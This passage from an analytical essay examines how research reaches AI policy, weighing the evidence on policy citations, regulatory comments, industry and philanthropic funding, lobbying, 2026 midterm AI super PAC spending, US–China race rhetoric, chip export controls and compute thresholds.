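That low figure probably understates how much officials use research on AI. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, and policy documents cited only 0.4% of the conference papers in the sample, compared with 4.4% of the journal articles. Citations also take years to accumulate. Policy documents had cited 6.5% of the publications from 2010 but only 0.8% of those from 2019, and the data end before most governments had begun to regulate AI. A low rate is also to be expected because much of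 mathematics has no bearing on policy.

The physical sciences and engineering had the lowest rate, at 0.62%. Physicists advised American presidents about the atomic bomb in letters and secret memoranda, and an index of published documents would have missed most of that advice. For the same reason, Overton is likely to be least informative about decisions driven by geopolitical incentives, since governments keep many of the documents about them secret.

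Murat and colleagues examined about 17.5 million policy documents and found that 7.7% cited scholarly research. The rate was 4.7% for government documents, 20.9% for intergovernmental organisations and 31.0% for think tanks. Governments publish about 86% of the documents in the index, but these figures imply that nearly half of the documents that cite research come from other organisations. A researcher with fifty policy citations may therefore have persuaded several think tanks without persuading any ministry.

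The mix of organisations that cite research also varies by country. *Characterising the policy landscape* (Adie, Hart and Shamash, 2026), written by Overton employees, looked at documents on COVID-19 that cited British research. Government bodies accounted for 65% of those documents in Britain and 24% in the United States.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The share of Overton's documents that cited research fell from about 14.5% in June 2020 to 7.7% in June 2025. Over that period Overton added millions of government documents, which seldom cite research, so the fall does not necessarily mean that officials lost interest in evidence.

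Overton also covers some places and subjects much better than others. Two thirds of its documents are in English, and these contain 83% of the scholarly references. Its software works best on Western reference styles and often misses citations in Chinese and Japanese documents. Documents on health and the economy cite research far more often than documents on law, where a binding rule on AI would appear.

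### Whose research policy documents cite

*Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (Asatani, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) examines 230,737 papers that intergovernmental organisations cited between 2015 and 2023. It sorts the papers into 23 fields and splits the credit for each paper equally among its authors. It then ranks the authors in each field and counts how many of the highest-ranked account for 30% of the cited work.

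In climate modelling, 258 people, or 0.62% of the authors with policy citations, produced 30% of the cited papers. If any author of a new paper already had eight or more papers with policy citations, its chance of getting one was above 10%, compared with an average of 0.71%. This explains much of why intergovernmental organisations cite so little work from China, Japan and South Korea, which have few authors with such a record.

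Asatani and colleagues suspect that personal connections help research get cited in policy documents. They matched 2,450 papers by the most influential climate scientists with papers by others on nearly identical topics. Policy documents had cited 50.1% of the first group and 28.1% of the second. But this comparison is partly circular, because the researchers had picked the influential scientists by counting their policy citations. Those scientists' papers would be cited more often than similar ones even if connections made no difference. More than a third of the scientists had also helped to write reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which is one of the organisations that cite this research. Some of the policy citations may therefore be scientists citing their own or their colleagues' work.

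AI is less concentrated. In the field that Asatani and colleagues call "Data Science and AI", it took 3.5% of authors to reach the 30% mark, and the leading authors did not form a close group of collaborators. The organisations citing them had no dominant hub, whereas climate modelling has the IPCC and the United Nations. Asatani and colleagues conclude that AI governance lacks a single coordinating hub, but the field they measured covers data science in general, and only some of it concerns risk or regulation.

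A field without a hub leaves room for more points of view, but officials may wait longer for an agreed answer. That wait is a disadvantage if Parson is right that official assessments moved governments to act on ozone when individual papers had not. The data end in 2023, two years before the first International AI Safety Report, which was intended as such an assessment for AI.

Two studies looked specifically at AI policy documents. *Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development* (Cabral and Salles-Filho, 2024) found that the number of such documents had risen substantially since 2018, led by the United States, the European Union and intergovernmental organisations. The research they cited came above all from the United States, with other rich countries and China also prominent, and much of it appeared in prestigious journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Officials may trust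 those journals more, or hear about them more often. But the study's database, Overton, also finds a journal article with a DOI more easily than a technical report on a company's website, so the method favours journals.

*How does scientific research influence policymaking?* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traced indirect citations through nearly 10,000 AI policy documents. It found that intergovernmental organisations often act as intermediaries, with an international report citing a paper and a government then citing the report. Counting only direct citations would miss the link between the paper and the government document. However, Asatani and colleagues found that 93.3% of all papers link to some intergovernmental document through a long enough chain of citations, so such a link is not enough to show that a paper influenced policy.

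### Republicans and Democrats cite different papers

In the United States, citations also depend on party. *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy*, by Furnas, LaPira and Wang, combines records from the federal government and from think tanks with known leanings. According to Ruiz-Branch's *Policy decisions affected by party affiliation, views about science*, Democrats in congressional committees cited science nearly twice as often as Republicans, and left-leaning think tanks cited it five times as often as right-leaning ones.

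The two parties also rarely cite the same work. A follow-up study, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026), examined congressional documents from 1995 to 2021 and publications by 121 think tanks. These sources cited nearly 200,000 papers roughly 425,000 times, and only 6.7% of the papers were cited by both sides, according to Kellogg Insight's *Divided in politics united in science*.

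That percentage is less alarming than it sounds. The papers averaged only about two citations each, and a paper with a single citation cannot have one from each party, so the overlap would be far below 100% even if party made no difference.

Still, the pattern fits what Weiss called the political model, in which people use research as ammunition. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds science used differently by policymakers in different parties* (2025) quotes Furnas on tariffs, where economists broadly agree about the effects but politicians with different commitments may cherry-pick findings. Politicians could treat AI research the same way if one party becomes closely identified with the issue. Total citations might then rise while fewer undecided legislators considered the cited research.

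### What commenters send to American regulators

Policy citations show what officials wrote down, but one can see what other people submitted to them by reading public comments on proposed rules. Before issuing a rule, an American agency must by law publish its proposal, accept written comments from anyone, and consider them. Agencies also ask for comments earlier, through requests for information.

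Some scholars worry that companies can dominate this process by submitting more technical material than anyone else can check. The law professor Wendy Wagner called this *information capture*. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of it in comments on AI.

The researchers searched the Federal Register, where agencies announce proposals, for terms such as "large language model". From the 208 results, they kept 40 dockets (public files, each on one proposal or request) at ten agencies. Each docket was strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. Together, the dockets had drawn 13,698 comments.

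Tran and colleagues then dropped 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, along with duplicates from mass campaigns and unreadable files. That left 2,664 comments, about a fifth of the total. Their results therefore describe longer comments, largely from organisations, and offer little evidence about what the public sent in. One of their statistical models covers all 2,664 comments but lists only 26 dockets, so it seems the other 14 had no comments left after this filtering.

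A language model extracted every citation from the comments. Its output was fairly accurate, with some mistakes, when the researchers compared it with 101 comments they had marked up by hand. They sorted the commenters into six types and the 26,540 citations into four: websites (54%), research articles (20%), government documents (19%) and legal sources (6%).

Longer comments contain more citations, so the researchers adjusted for length. They also adjusted for differences between dockets and for organisations that commented repeatedly. A business comment of typical length had about four citations. The table shows how many citations the other groups included relative to a business comment of the same length, so 2 means twice as many.

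| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 8.16 | 1.19* |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.20 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 5.57 | 2.84* |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 1.13* | 3.33 |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.48 |

(An asterisk marks a difference from businesses that could be due to chance.)

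Businesses cited less research than universities, civil society organisations and government bodies. Trade associations, which often represent businesses, cited about as much research as businesses did, but over three times as many legal sources. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with companies describing their experience and associations making the legal case.

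These figures are rates per comment, but Wagner's worry was about total volume. Businesses also cited less research in total than universities and civil society, even though they submitted more comments than any other group. Of 3,812 research works that organisations cited, 64% appeared in comments from universities and civil society, and 31% in comments from businesses and trade associations.

Self-citation was common among other commenters as well as businesses. Over half of the 779 commenters checked for it cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 of them accounted for 55% of all such citations. Those 38 included thirteen civil society organisations, ten businesses and nine universities. Of the research articles that universities cited, 40% were their own, compared with 16% for businesses. When businesses cited their own research, however, 64% of it had not yet been peer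 reviewed.

Preprints, or unreviewed papers, made up 42% of the research that commenters cited. This is another reason to distrust the 0.93% figure for mathematics and computer science, since Fang and colleagues looked only at publications in Web of Science, which mostly covers journals and conference proceedings.

Tran and colleagues conclude that the comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture. They also call civil society organisations "honest brokers", political scientist Roger Pielke's term for experts who widen a decision-maker's range of options. They class businesses as "issue advocates", who narrow it.

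The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second goes beyond the evidence. An organisation can cite fifty papers that all support one policy, and its comment would still be advocacy. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not record which policies a comment favoured or how it used each source. They also do not know what was on the websites that supplied over half of the citations. Some AI companies publish safety tests and technical reports on their own sites, and the coding would count these as websites even when they contain original research.

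Comments on other products do suggest that industries rely on weaker evidence. Tran and colleagues cite a 2017 study of comments on American tobacco rules, in which Natalie Hemmerich and colleagues found that opponents relied more than supporters on sources that lacked peer review or had a conflict of interest.

### Whether regulators use what they receive

Tran and colleagues could not test whether any of this evidence changed a decision, because many of the dockets have not produced a regulation. They summarise research on other American rules, which gives some idea of what to expect.

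Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that agencies respond to comments and that businesses disproportionately influence final rules. If this also holds for AI, businesses have outsized influence despite citing much less research than universities do, which would suggest that something other than scholarly references persuades regulators. In a survey of 115 former EPA officials, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. A company can supply both without citing research, because it knows what its product does and what a rule would cost. But the businesses in Yackee's studies might also have influenced rules because they had lawyers ready to sue or allies in Congress.

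Other researchers have used computers to compare large numbers of comments with the resulting rules, and found at best a weak link between what commenters asked for and what they got. So the evidence on influence is mixed even where rules exist. For AI, nobody has shown that university comments have changed the text of any rule, although they contain eight times as many research citations as business comments.

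### Two ways to miscount

Officials may cite research to justify a decision they have already made, a practice known as symbolic use. The Pentagon seems to have done this in 1985, when it used the research on nuclear winter to defend its existing policies. If Overton had existed then, its software could have recorded a policy citation for the nuclear winter scientists, even though the Pentagon rejected what many of them wanted in the same document.

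Agencies may often cite material that did not change their decisions. Tran and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Alexander Love analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, the binding text of the rule had not changed. Agencies often cited comments they later rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide. These figures cover citations to comments, and agencies may treat scholarly papers differently. But a regulator who expects a lawsuit has a similar reason to cite research, even if nobody at the agency read it before the decision.

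Citation counts can also miss research that influenced a law, because American statutes do not have bibliographies. Congress acted on Molina and Rowland's warning in 1977 when it authorized the EPA to protect the ozone layer. A count of references in the law would miss their influence, though this is one of the clearest cases of research shaping policy. AI laws can also draw on research without citing it, for instance when they set a compute threshold without giving a source for the number.

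Because of these two errors, a citation count, high or low, is weak evidence of whether research mattered. The errors do not cancel out, because decorative citations raise the counts of researchers whom officials find useful to name, while uncited ideas lower the counts of those whose work has become common knowledge.

*The Selective Use of Physics Knowledge in Policy* (Lee and Yoon, 2026) tried to distinguish influence from citation. It took 757 policy documents that cited physics papers and counted how often other policy documents cited them. Documents that drew on interdisciplinary physics, which policymakers cite heavily, had no more influence by this measure than others. Those that cited geophysics had about 24% more, probably because climate change is politically prominent. This method improves on a simple count, but it still uses citations to measure influence, so both errors remain.

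Drafts would be a better guide to the influence of research. If an agency added a reference after settling a rule's wording, the research probably didn't shape that wording. If a definition from a paper appears in the first draft and survives into the law, the paper probably mattered, whether or not the law cites it. A fair study would also record how much companies stood to lose from each rule, which Overton does not do, and check whether research appears as often in the early drafts of costly rules as in those of cheap ones.

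## Who pays for research and who presses governments

Someone has to choose a research question and pay for the work before officials can cite the results. Companies with a stake in AI can therefore affect policy both by funding or hiring the researchers and by lobbying the officials who read the results.

### Industry's share of AI research

In a 2023 *Science* article, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured how far AI research had moved from universities into companies. According to MIT Sloan's summary, roughly 70% of people with a PhD in AI took jobs in industry, compared with 20% two decades earlier. Industry's models were on average 29 times larger than those of universities. Companies also produced 96% of the largest models, and the leading model on a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) came from industry 91% of the time. Most of the data end in 2020 or 2021,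 before ChatGPT's release.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 95 notable models released in 2025, of which companies made 87 (91.6%) and universities made one. The company share is not directly comparable with the earlier 96%, which covered only the largest models. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95. Outsiders can still test how such a model behaves, but cannot repeat its training to find out what caused a fault.

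Independent replication would make a company's safety results more credible to officials, but few outsiders seem to check even the published work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of keeping an AI system's goals and behaviour acceptable to people. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. With only ten papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%, and one person classified all the papers.

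### What companies study

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They searched the titles and abstracts for words that suggest high-stakes uses or harms, such as "hospital", "misinformation" and "persuasive". Only 4% of the companies' papers matched. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies neglect the risks of products already in use, partly for commercial reasons.

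But the figure for universities was only 6%. Universities don't sell chatbots, so companies' fear of hurting their sales can explain only a small part of the shortage, unless industry also influences what universities study.

The incentive is easier to see in individual topics. The table splits credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, as Strauss and colleagues did.

| Topic | Company papers | University papers | University papers per company paper |
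|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 1,527 | 3,578 | 2.3 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 24 | 28 | 1.2 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 2.1 |
| Behaviour, including persuasion and flattery | 6 | 16 | 2.7 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 4.0 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 6.6 |

Companies wrote about accuracy at twice the rate of universities, which makes commercial sense because customers will not pay for a model that invents facts. They wrote far less about misinformation, which mostly harms people other than the customer. But the numbers are small, and universities have their own reasons to study some of the topics, such as the hospitals many of them run.

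The count also leaves out system cards, the documents in which developers report safety tests of a new model. Companies publish some of their work on persuasion and misuse there, so 4% probably understates how much they do. Safety research overall made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', though the companies' most cited work was on alignment and testing, mostly before release.

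Companies' choices of what to study matter more than their number of papers would suggest, because those papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. An official who looks for the best-known research on AI safety will mostly find work on questions that companies chose.

### University researchers and their partners

For *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research* (2024), Berman, Williams and Cohen interviewed 90 academics in six university AI networks, two each in the United States, Britain and Australia. Some said they had adjusted their research to match what companies were interested in. Others worried more that companies would lose interest in their work. One humanities scholar admitted making a pragmatic choice to build "a research agenda that could get funded".

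Much of the pressure on researchers to work with companies came from governments and universities. National funders rewarded research with industrial partners, and universities could make promotion depend on arranging such partnerships. A ministry that wants economic growth can therefore push researchers towards companies without any company asking for it. Some of those researchers may later advise the same government on how to regulate the companies they worked with.

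This study cannot show how common the pressure is, because the academics all belonged to networks with "AI" in their branding and the interviewers found some of them through other participants. The pressure it describes also concerns the choice of topic. Dropping a question because nobody will fund it is quite different from changing a result, and interviews are a poor way to detect changed results. They also cannot show that the abandoned research would have influenced a policy.

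### Philanthropic money

Much research on catastrophic AI risk depends on a few donors. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, has provided $336 million for AI safety research, according to AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group that criticises the focus on superintelligence. With such support, researchers worried about extinction built their own institutions outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that this freed them from some of academia's drawbacks but may also have deprived them of some of its strengths.

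In a 2024 paper, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping groups in this field have merged into a single epistemic community. These include effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, and longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future. The paper describes how members recruit and produce knowledge through online forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions, and how they took jobs in AI companies, universities and policy organisations, much as arms-control experts moved from RAND into government. In 2022 much of the field's money came from the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed that year with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it.

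Philanthropists can influence which questions researchers study as easily as companies can. A prize, for instance, attracts people to the problem the donor wants solved. Donors may also have a commercial interest. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest donors to AI safety, were among Anthropic's first investors.

Critics of the field have feared for their funding too. Two researchers who published a critique of its methods wrote on a forum that they had lost friends and collaborators over it. People disputed whether effective altruist donors would stop supporting them and their institutions. A reply on the same forum stated that anyone who had predicted this did not speak for Open Philanthropy, and the head of another fund wrote that it would like to pay for such critiques. If these replies were accurate, the fear may have been unfounded, but researchers who share it will still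 censor themselves.

The critics also have backers. Strauss and colleagues, who blame companies' priorities partly on an ideology of existential risk, received money from three foundations, including the Omidyar Network. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), which counted 87 industry models, had Google, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy among its supporters, according to a third-party summary. Few readers would doubt the count for that reason. Knowing who paid for a study helps a reader decide where to check for bias, but it doesn't establish that the study is biased.

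Donors may get more influence from the people they support than from published papers. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker who posts as lukeprog credits most concrete progress on worst-case AI risks to dozens of people working for years, mostly out of public view. The grantmaker's examples include government AI safety institutes, export controls on chips and the European Union's draft code of practice for AI developers. A grantmaker has an interest in believing this, but if it is true, citation counts don't measure most of what the money achieved.

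### How companies press officials

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about industry's influence on American AI policy. Fifteen described *agenda-setting*, in which companies steer discussion towards some problems and away from others, or supply the standards and measurements that officials use. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, such as meetings with legislators. Ten mentioned *academic capture*, in which companies influence researchers who in turn influence officials, and nine said companies control what information officials receive.

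Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as industry influence that results in policy harmful to the public interest. This excludes good laws that a company persuaded a legislature to pass and bad laws that no company wanted. Stigler expected an industry to seek rules that keep out competitors, but these experts worried mainly about weak rules or none at all.

The experts came from universities, government and civil society, not from the companies they were describing. The number of experts who mentioned a method is weak evidence of how often companies use it or how well it works. Agenda-setting may have been mentioned most often because academics and policy staff see it at conferences, while few of them attend lobbyists' meetings with senators. To prove capture, one would need to know what the policy would have been without the industry's influence, and agree on what the public interest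 required.

Lobbying totals have a similar weakness, because they don't show what companies asked for. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of American lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry organisations hired 85% of them. American companies must report how much they spend on federal lobbying and on which issues, but not how much goes to each issue. A frontier developer might lobby for cheaper electricity, for government contracts and against a safety bill in the same quarter, and report only the total. Two developers could also report equal sums after lobbying for opposite things.

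### AI money in the 2026 elections

American campaign finance shows more clearly what donors want. In the 2026 midterm elections, two rival networks spent heavily on AI policy, mostly through *super PACs*, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future favours light federal rules and preemption of state laws. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. NOTUS reports that it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Public First wants stricter safeguards and has fought preemption. The $20 million that Anthropic gave its nonprofit arm, reported in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), equals about four hours of Anthropic's revenue at its average rate for the first nine months of 2026.

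NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives totals from after the vote, when two races Leading the Future had entered were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |
| On Alex Bores | $8 million against | $15 million for |

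Bores, a New York state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI models, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. His supporters' network spent nearly twice as much as his opponents', although people often describe him as a victim of the industry's money.

According to an article reposted by the office of Rep. Lieu, a California congressman, Leading the Future supported the RAISE Act after Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties before she signed it, but the network still opposed the bill's sponsor, Bores, who had wanted a stricter law. The changes had already passed when New Yorkers voted, so the campaign could no longer affect the law's text, though it could punish Bores and perhaps discourage other legislators.

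Both networks were much more cautious after the primaries. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that AI super PACs changed tactics because of a bipartisan backlash. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to his analysis of federal records, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future had also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which makes it harder to tell what the money paid for. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

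Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. This was the largest general-election expenditure, but Graham lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

### Reading the election result

About 85% of Leading the Future's candidates won, compared with 59% of Public First's. The gap reflects the choice of candidates more than the effect of the spending, because Leading the Future backed many people in safe seats who would have won anyway. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, relaying a WIRED report.

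Those defeats are not good evidence against the power of money either. Democrats did well across the country, so Republicans with AI money might have lost without it too, although *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, presents the election as a repudiation of Silicon Valley's largest donors. In one exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do more harm than good. Many were probably thinking of new data centres or their jobs, and voters who oppose a data centre do not necessarily want stricter safety tests.

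Leading the Future's preference for safe seats makes more sense if the network wanted the kind of access that Kalla and Broockman found donors get. It may have expected winners to remember its help, including those who had never taken a position on AI.

Campaign spending can also influence legislators it doesn't target. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, told WIRED that the network wanted to intimidate lawmakers into keeping quiet about AI safety. If a legislator drops a bill because of what happened to Bores, the spending has worked, but no record will show it. Money held in reserve may have the same effect. In June the tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* listed two dormant Meta committees with a combined $65 million.

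The spending may also have had the opposite effect. Bores said it had drawn attention to AI as an issue, and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also reports that the industry's groups made the technology more visible to voters. Two sponsors of far-reaching state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in Congress with Public First's help. The new Congress's bills will be better evidence of what either network's spending achieved than the number of seats won.

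### Whether the richer side wins

The richer side did not reliably win in the Washington lobbying contests that Frank Baumgartner and colleagues studied for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They drew a random sample of 98 issues on which lobbyists were active around 2000, interviewed more than 300 people involved, and followed each issue for up to four years. Differences in money, staff and connections predicted outcomes only weakly, and policy did not change at all on most issues.

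One reason is that rich organisations often oppose each other or side with poor ones. In AI policy, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI's president funded opposing networks. Another is that existing policy reflects earlier contests between the same interests. Those who favour it need only prevent change, which is much easier than achieving it.

Companies that want no federal safety law can win by delay. But delay works against Leading the Future on preemption, because Congress would have to pass a new law to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although much of the industry had wanted the ban.

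Baumgartner and colleagues' result has limits. Their data predate super PACs. A side that expects to lose may also spend more, which would hide some of the effect of its money. Meng and Rode tried to allow for this and found that lobbying reduced the Waxman–Markey climate bill's chances. Baumgartner and colleagues also sampled only issues that lobbyists were working on, which leaves out those that never reached Washington's agenda, where most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study saw industry's influence.

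### The argument from China

A government might refuse to restrain AI even if companies spent nothing on politics, because it wanted the technology before its rivals. American officials have made this argument openly since January 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order making it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order directed agencies to find and undo measures from his predecessor's AI order that hindered that policy.

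In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He added that when a large company asks for safety rules, officials should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Vance was using an argument close to Stigler's theory as a reason to discount warnings.

The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, predicted that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. A December order claimed that American companies had to be free of burdensome regulation to win a race with adversaries for supremacy, and it told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In January 2026, the Pentagon's AI strategy told the department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

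In the earlier example of two racing states, this reasoning is sound for a state that expects its rival to race, unless the chance of disaster is above 15%. But these texts mostly take China's behaviour as given and do not estimate the danger. If the danger is large enough to create an assurance game, the useful question is whether each country could verify the other's restraint, but a government that has announced a race has less reason to ask it.

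The American texts leave some room for research on risk. The Action Plan called for research on how AI models reach their outputs and for tests of whether frontier models could help someone build weapons. This research fits the geopolitical incentive because a military needs systems it can control and wants to know what a rival's models can do. Rivalry can also be a reason to limit the largest companies. Brookings quotes a national commission's conclusion that consolidation of the AI industry "threatens U.S. technological competitiveness".

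Three days after the Action Plan, China's government published its own plan, which called for international cooperation on AI, including its safety. This is weak evidence that China would hold back. A country that is behind has the most to gain from shared rules, and in August China's State Council ordered the rapid adoption of AI across the economy.

The limits on chip exports cost American companies sales, which suggests that some American officials mean what they say about competition with China. But in December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, one of its more powerful chips, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology. It is still odd to treat a state's safety law as a threat to the American lead while letting China buy better chips, and at least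 some of the talk about China is probably a justification for opposing rules that officials disliked anyway.

Daniel Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024) tested which arguments about AI spread from the public to Congress. Schiff sorted about five million public Twitter messages, and messages by members of Congress from 2017 to 2020, by whether they presented AI as an economic, geopolitical or ethical matter. He then statistically modelled the order in which attention rose and fell. When the public talked more about AI, members of Congress tended to do so afterwards. The public's economic messages had this effect, but its geopolitical and ethical messages did not.

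The timing does not prove influence, because the same news could have reached the public first and politicians a little later. The messages also predate ChatGPT. Still, the result casts doubt on the hope that public concern about ethics will lead legislators to the research on it. It also does not suggest that the geopolitical argument is especially powerful, which is consistent with Schiff and Schiff's later experiment on state legislators.

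The argument about China may therefore influence presidents and defence officials more than legislators. We can't tell from public texts how far those officials believe it. Historians can now read the Interim Committee's minutes on the atomic bomb, but the equivalent papers on AI will probably stay secret for decades.

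## AI rules traced back to research

AI rules are public, so readers can compare them with what researchers had proposed, even if officials' reasons stay secret. Five rules adopted since 2022 have at least a plausible origin in research. Governments have since loosened, revoked, delayed or replaced parts of four of them.

### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Over the previous two years, Saif Khan and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research institute at Georgetown University, had mapped where chips and chipmaking machines come from. They found that China depended on a few American, Dutch and Japanese companies for machines it could not yet build itself. Officials who wanted to slow China down could use these findings to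 see which sales to stop.

Some of CSET's researchers could bring their work into government themselves. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, and Tarun Chhabra, a fellow there, took White House jobs on technology and national security in 2021, and Khan later joined the National Security Council's staff. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million to start, which may be one reason its grantmaker counts the controls among the field's successes.

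The research probably affected the design of the controls more than the decision to have them. The US government had already pressed the Dutch government to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and in 2020 it cut the Chinese company Huawei off from many foreign-made chips. It would probably have tightened its rules without CSET's research, though perhaps targeted them less well. CSET's studies also explained how to keep a lead over a rival, so their influence is weak evidence that governments act on warnings about danger.

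Nvidia, which sold most of the chips, first adapted to the rule and then lobbied against it. The 2022 limit applied to fast chips that had fast links to other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower links. A year later, the Commerce Department removed link speed from the criteria. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, argued that shutting American companies out of China would help Chinese competitors. In January 2026, the department began to consider sales of the H200 chip case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Under the conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half of what American customers received, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and Chinese buyers had to follow export compliance procedures.

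The loosening had less effect than Nvidia had hoped, partly because Beijing restricted imports to encourage the use of Chinese chips. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting approval to enter the mainland. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of chips of that generation to China in the quarter ending in October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped these sales, without giving a reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

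A day earlier, the Commerce Department had issued an interim rule to close a gap in the controls that had let Chinese firms remotely use advanced chips in data centres abroad. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* quotes the president of the Chinese company Tencent as saying the rule "sets everyone back in China". The rule also covers shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China*.

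A recent study reported numerical patterns in Chinese models that suggest their developers trained them on banned chips. American officials were already making that accusation, so the study may have strengthened their case more than it changed their minds. The US ban on selling the best chips to China has lasted under presidents of both parties, although it reduces a very powerful company's sales.

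### Compute thresholds

Governments that want to regulate only the most capable AI models need a way to identify them. Research on *scaling laws* had found that language models improve fairly predictably with more training computation. Developers also know roughly how much computation a model will need before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, institutes and several AI companies discussed defining frontier AI by training compute and gave 10²⁶ operations as a possible cut-off.

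President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same number, requiring companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government and share their safety test results. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. California's threshold is also 10²⁶.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁵ operations. That is nine times the European threshold but just under the American one, which the model would cross with 2 trillion more tokens.

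Critics objected that compute is a poor measure of danger. A small model trained on data about viruses could be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements, and better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. If the compute needed fell by two thirds each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2026, below both thresholds.

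*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts that compute can be a poor proxy for risk but defends compute thresholds because nothing else may be workable until governments can evaluate models well themselves. The harm from a bad threshold also depends on what crossing it triggers. If a company only has to register its model, the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork.

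President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but the European and Californian thresholds remain. The influence of research is easier to see here than in most rules because a number is easy to recognise. The idea of measuring compute came more clearly from researchers than the choice of 10²⁶ did. The order includes no explanation for that figure, and officials who needed a round number above every existing model might have chosen it without the research.

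### California's two bills

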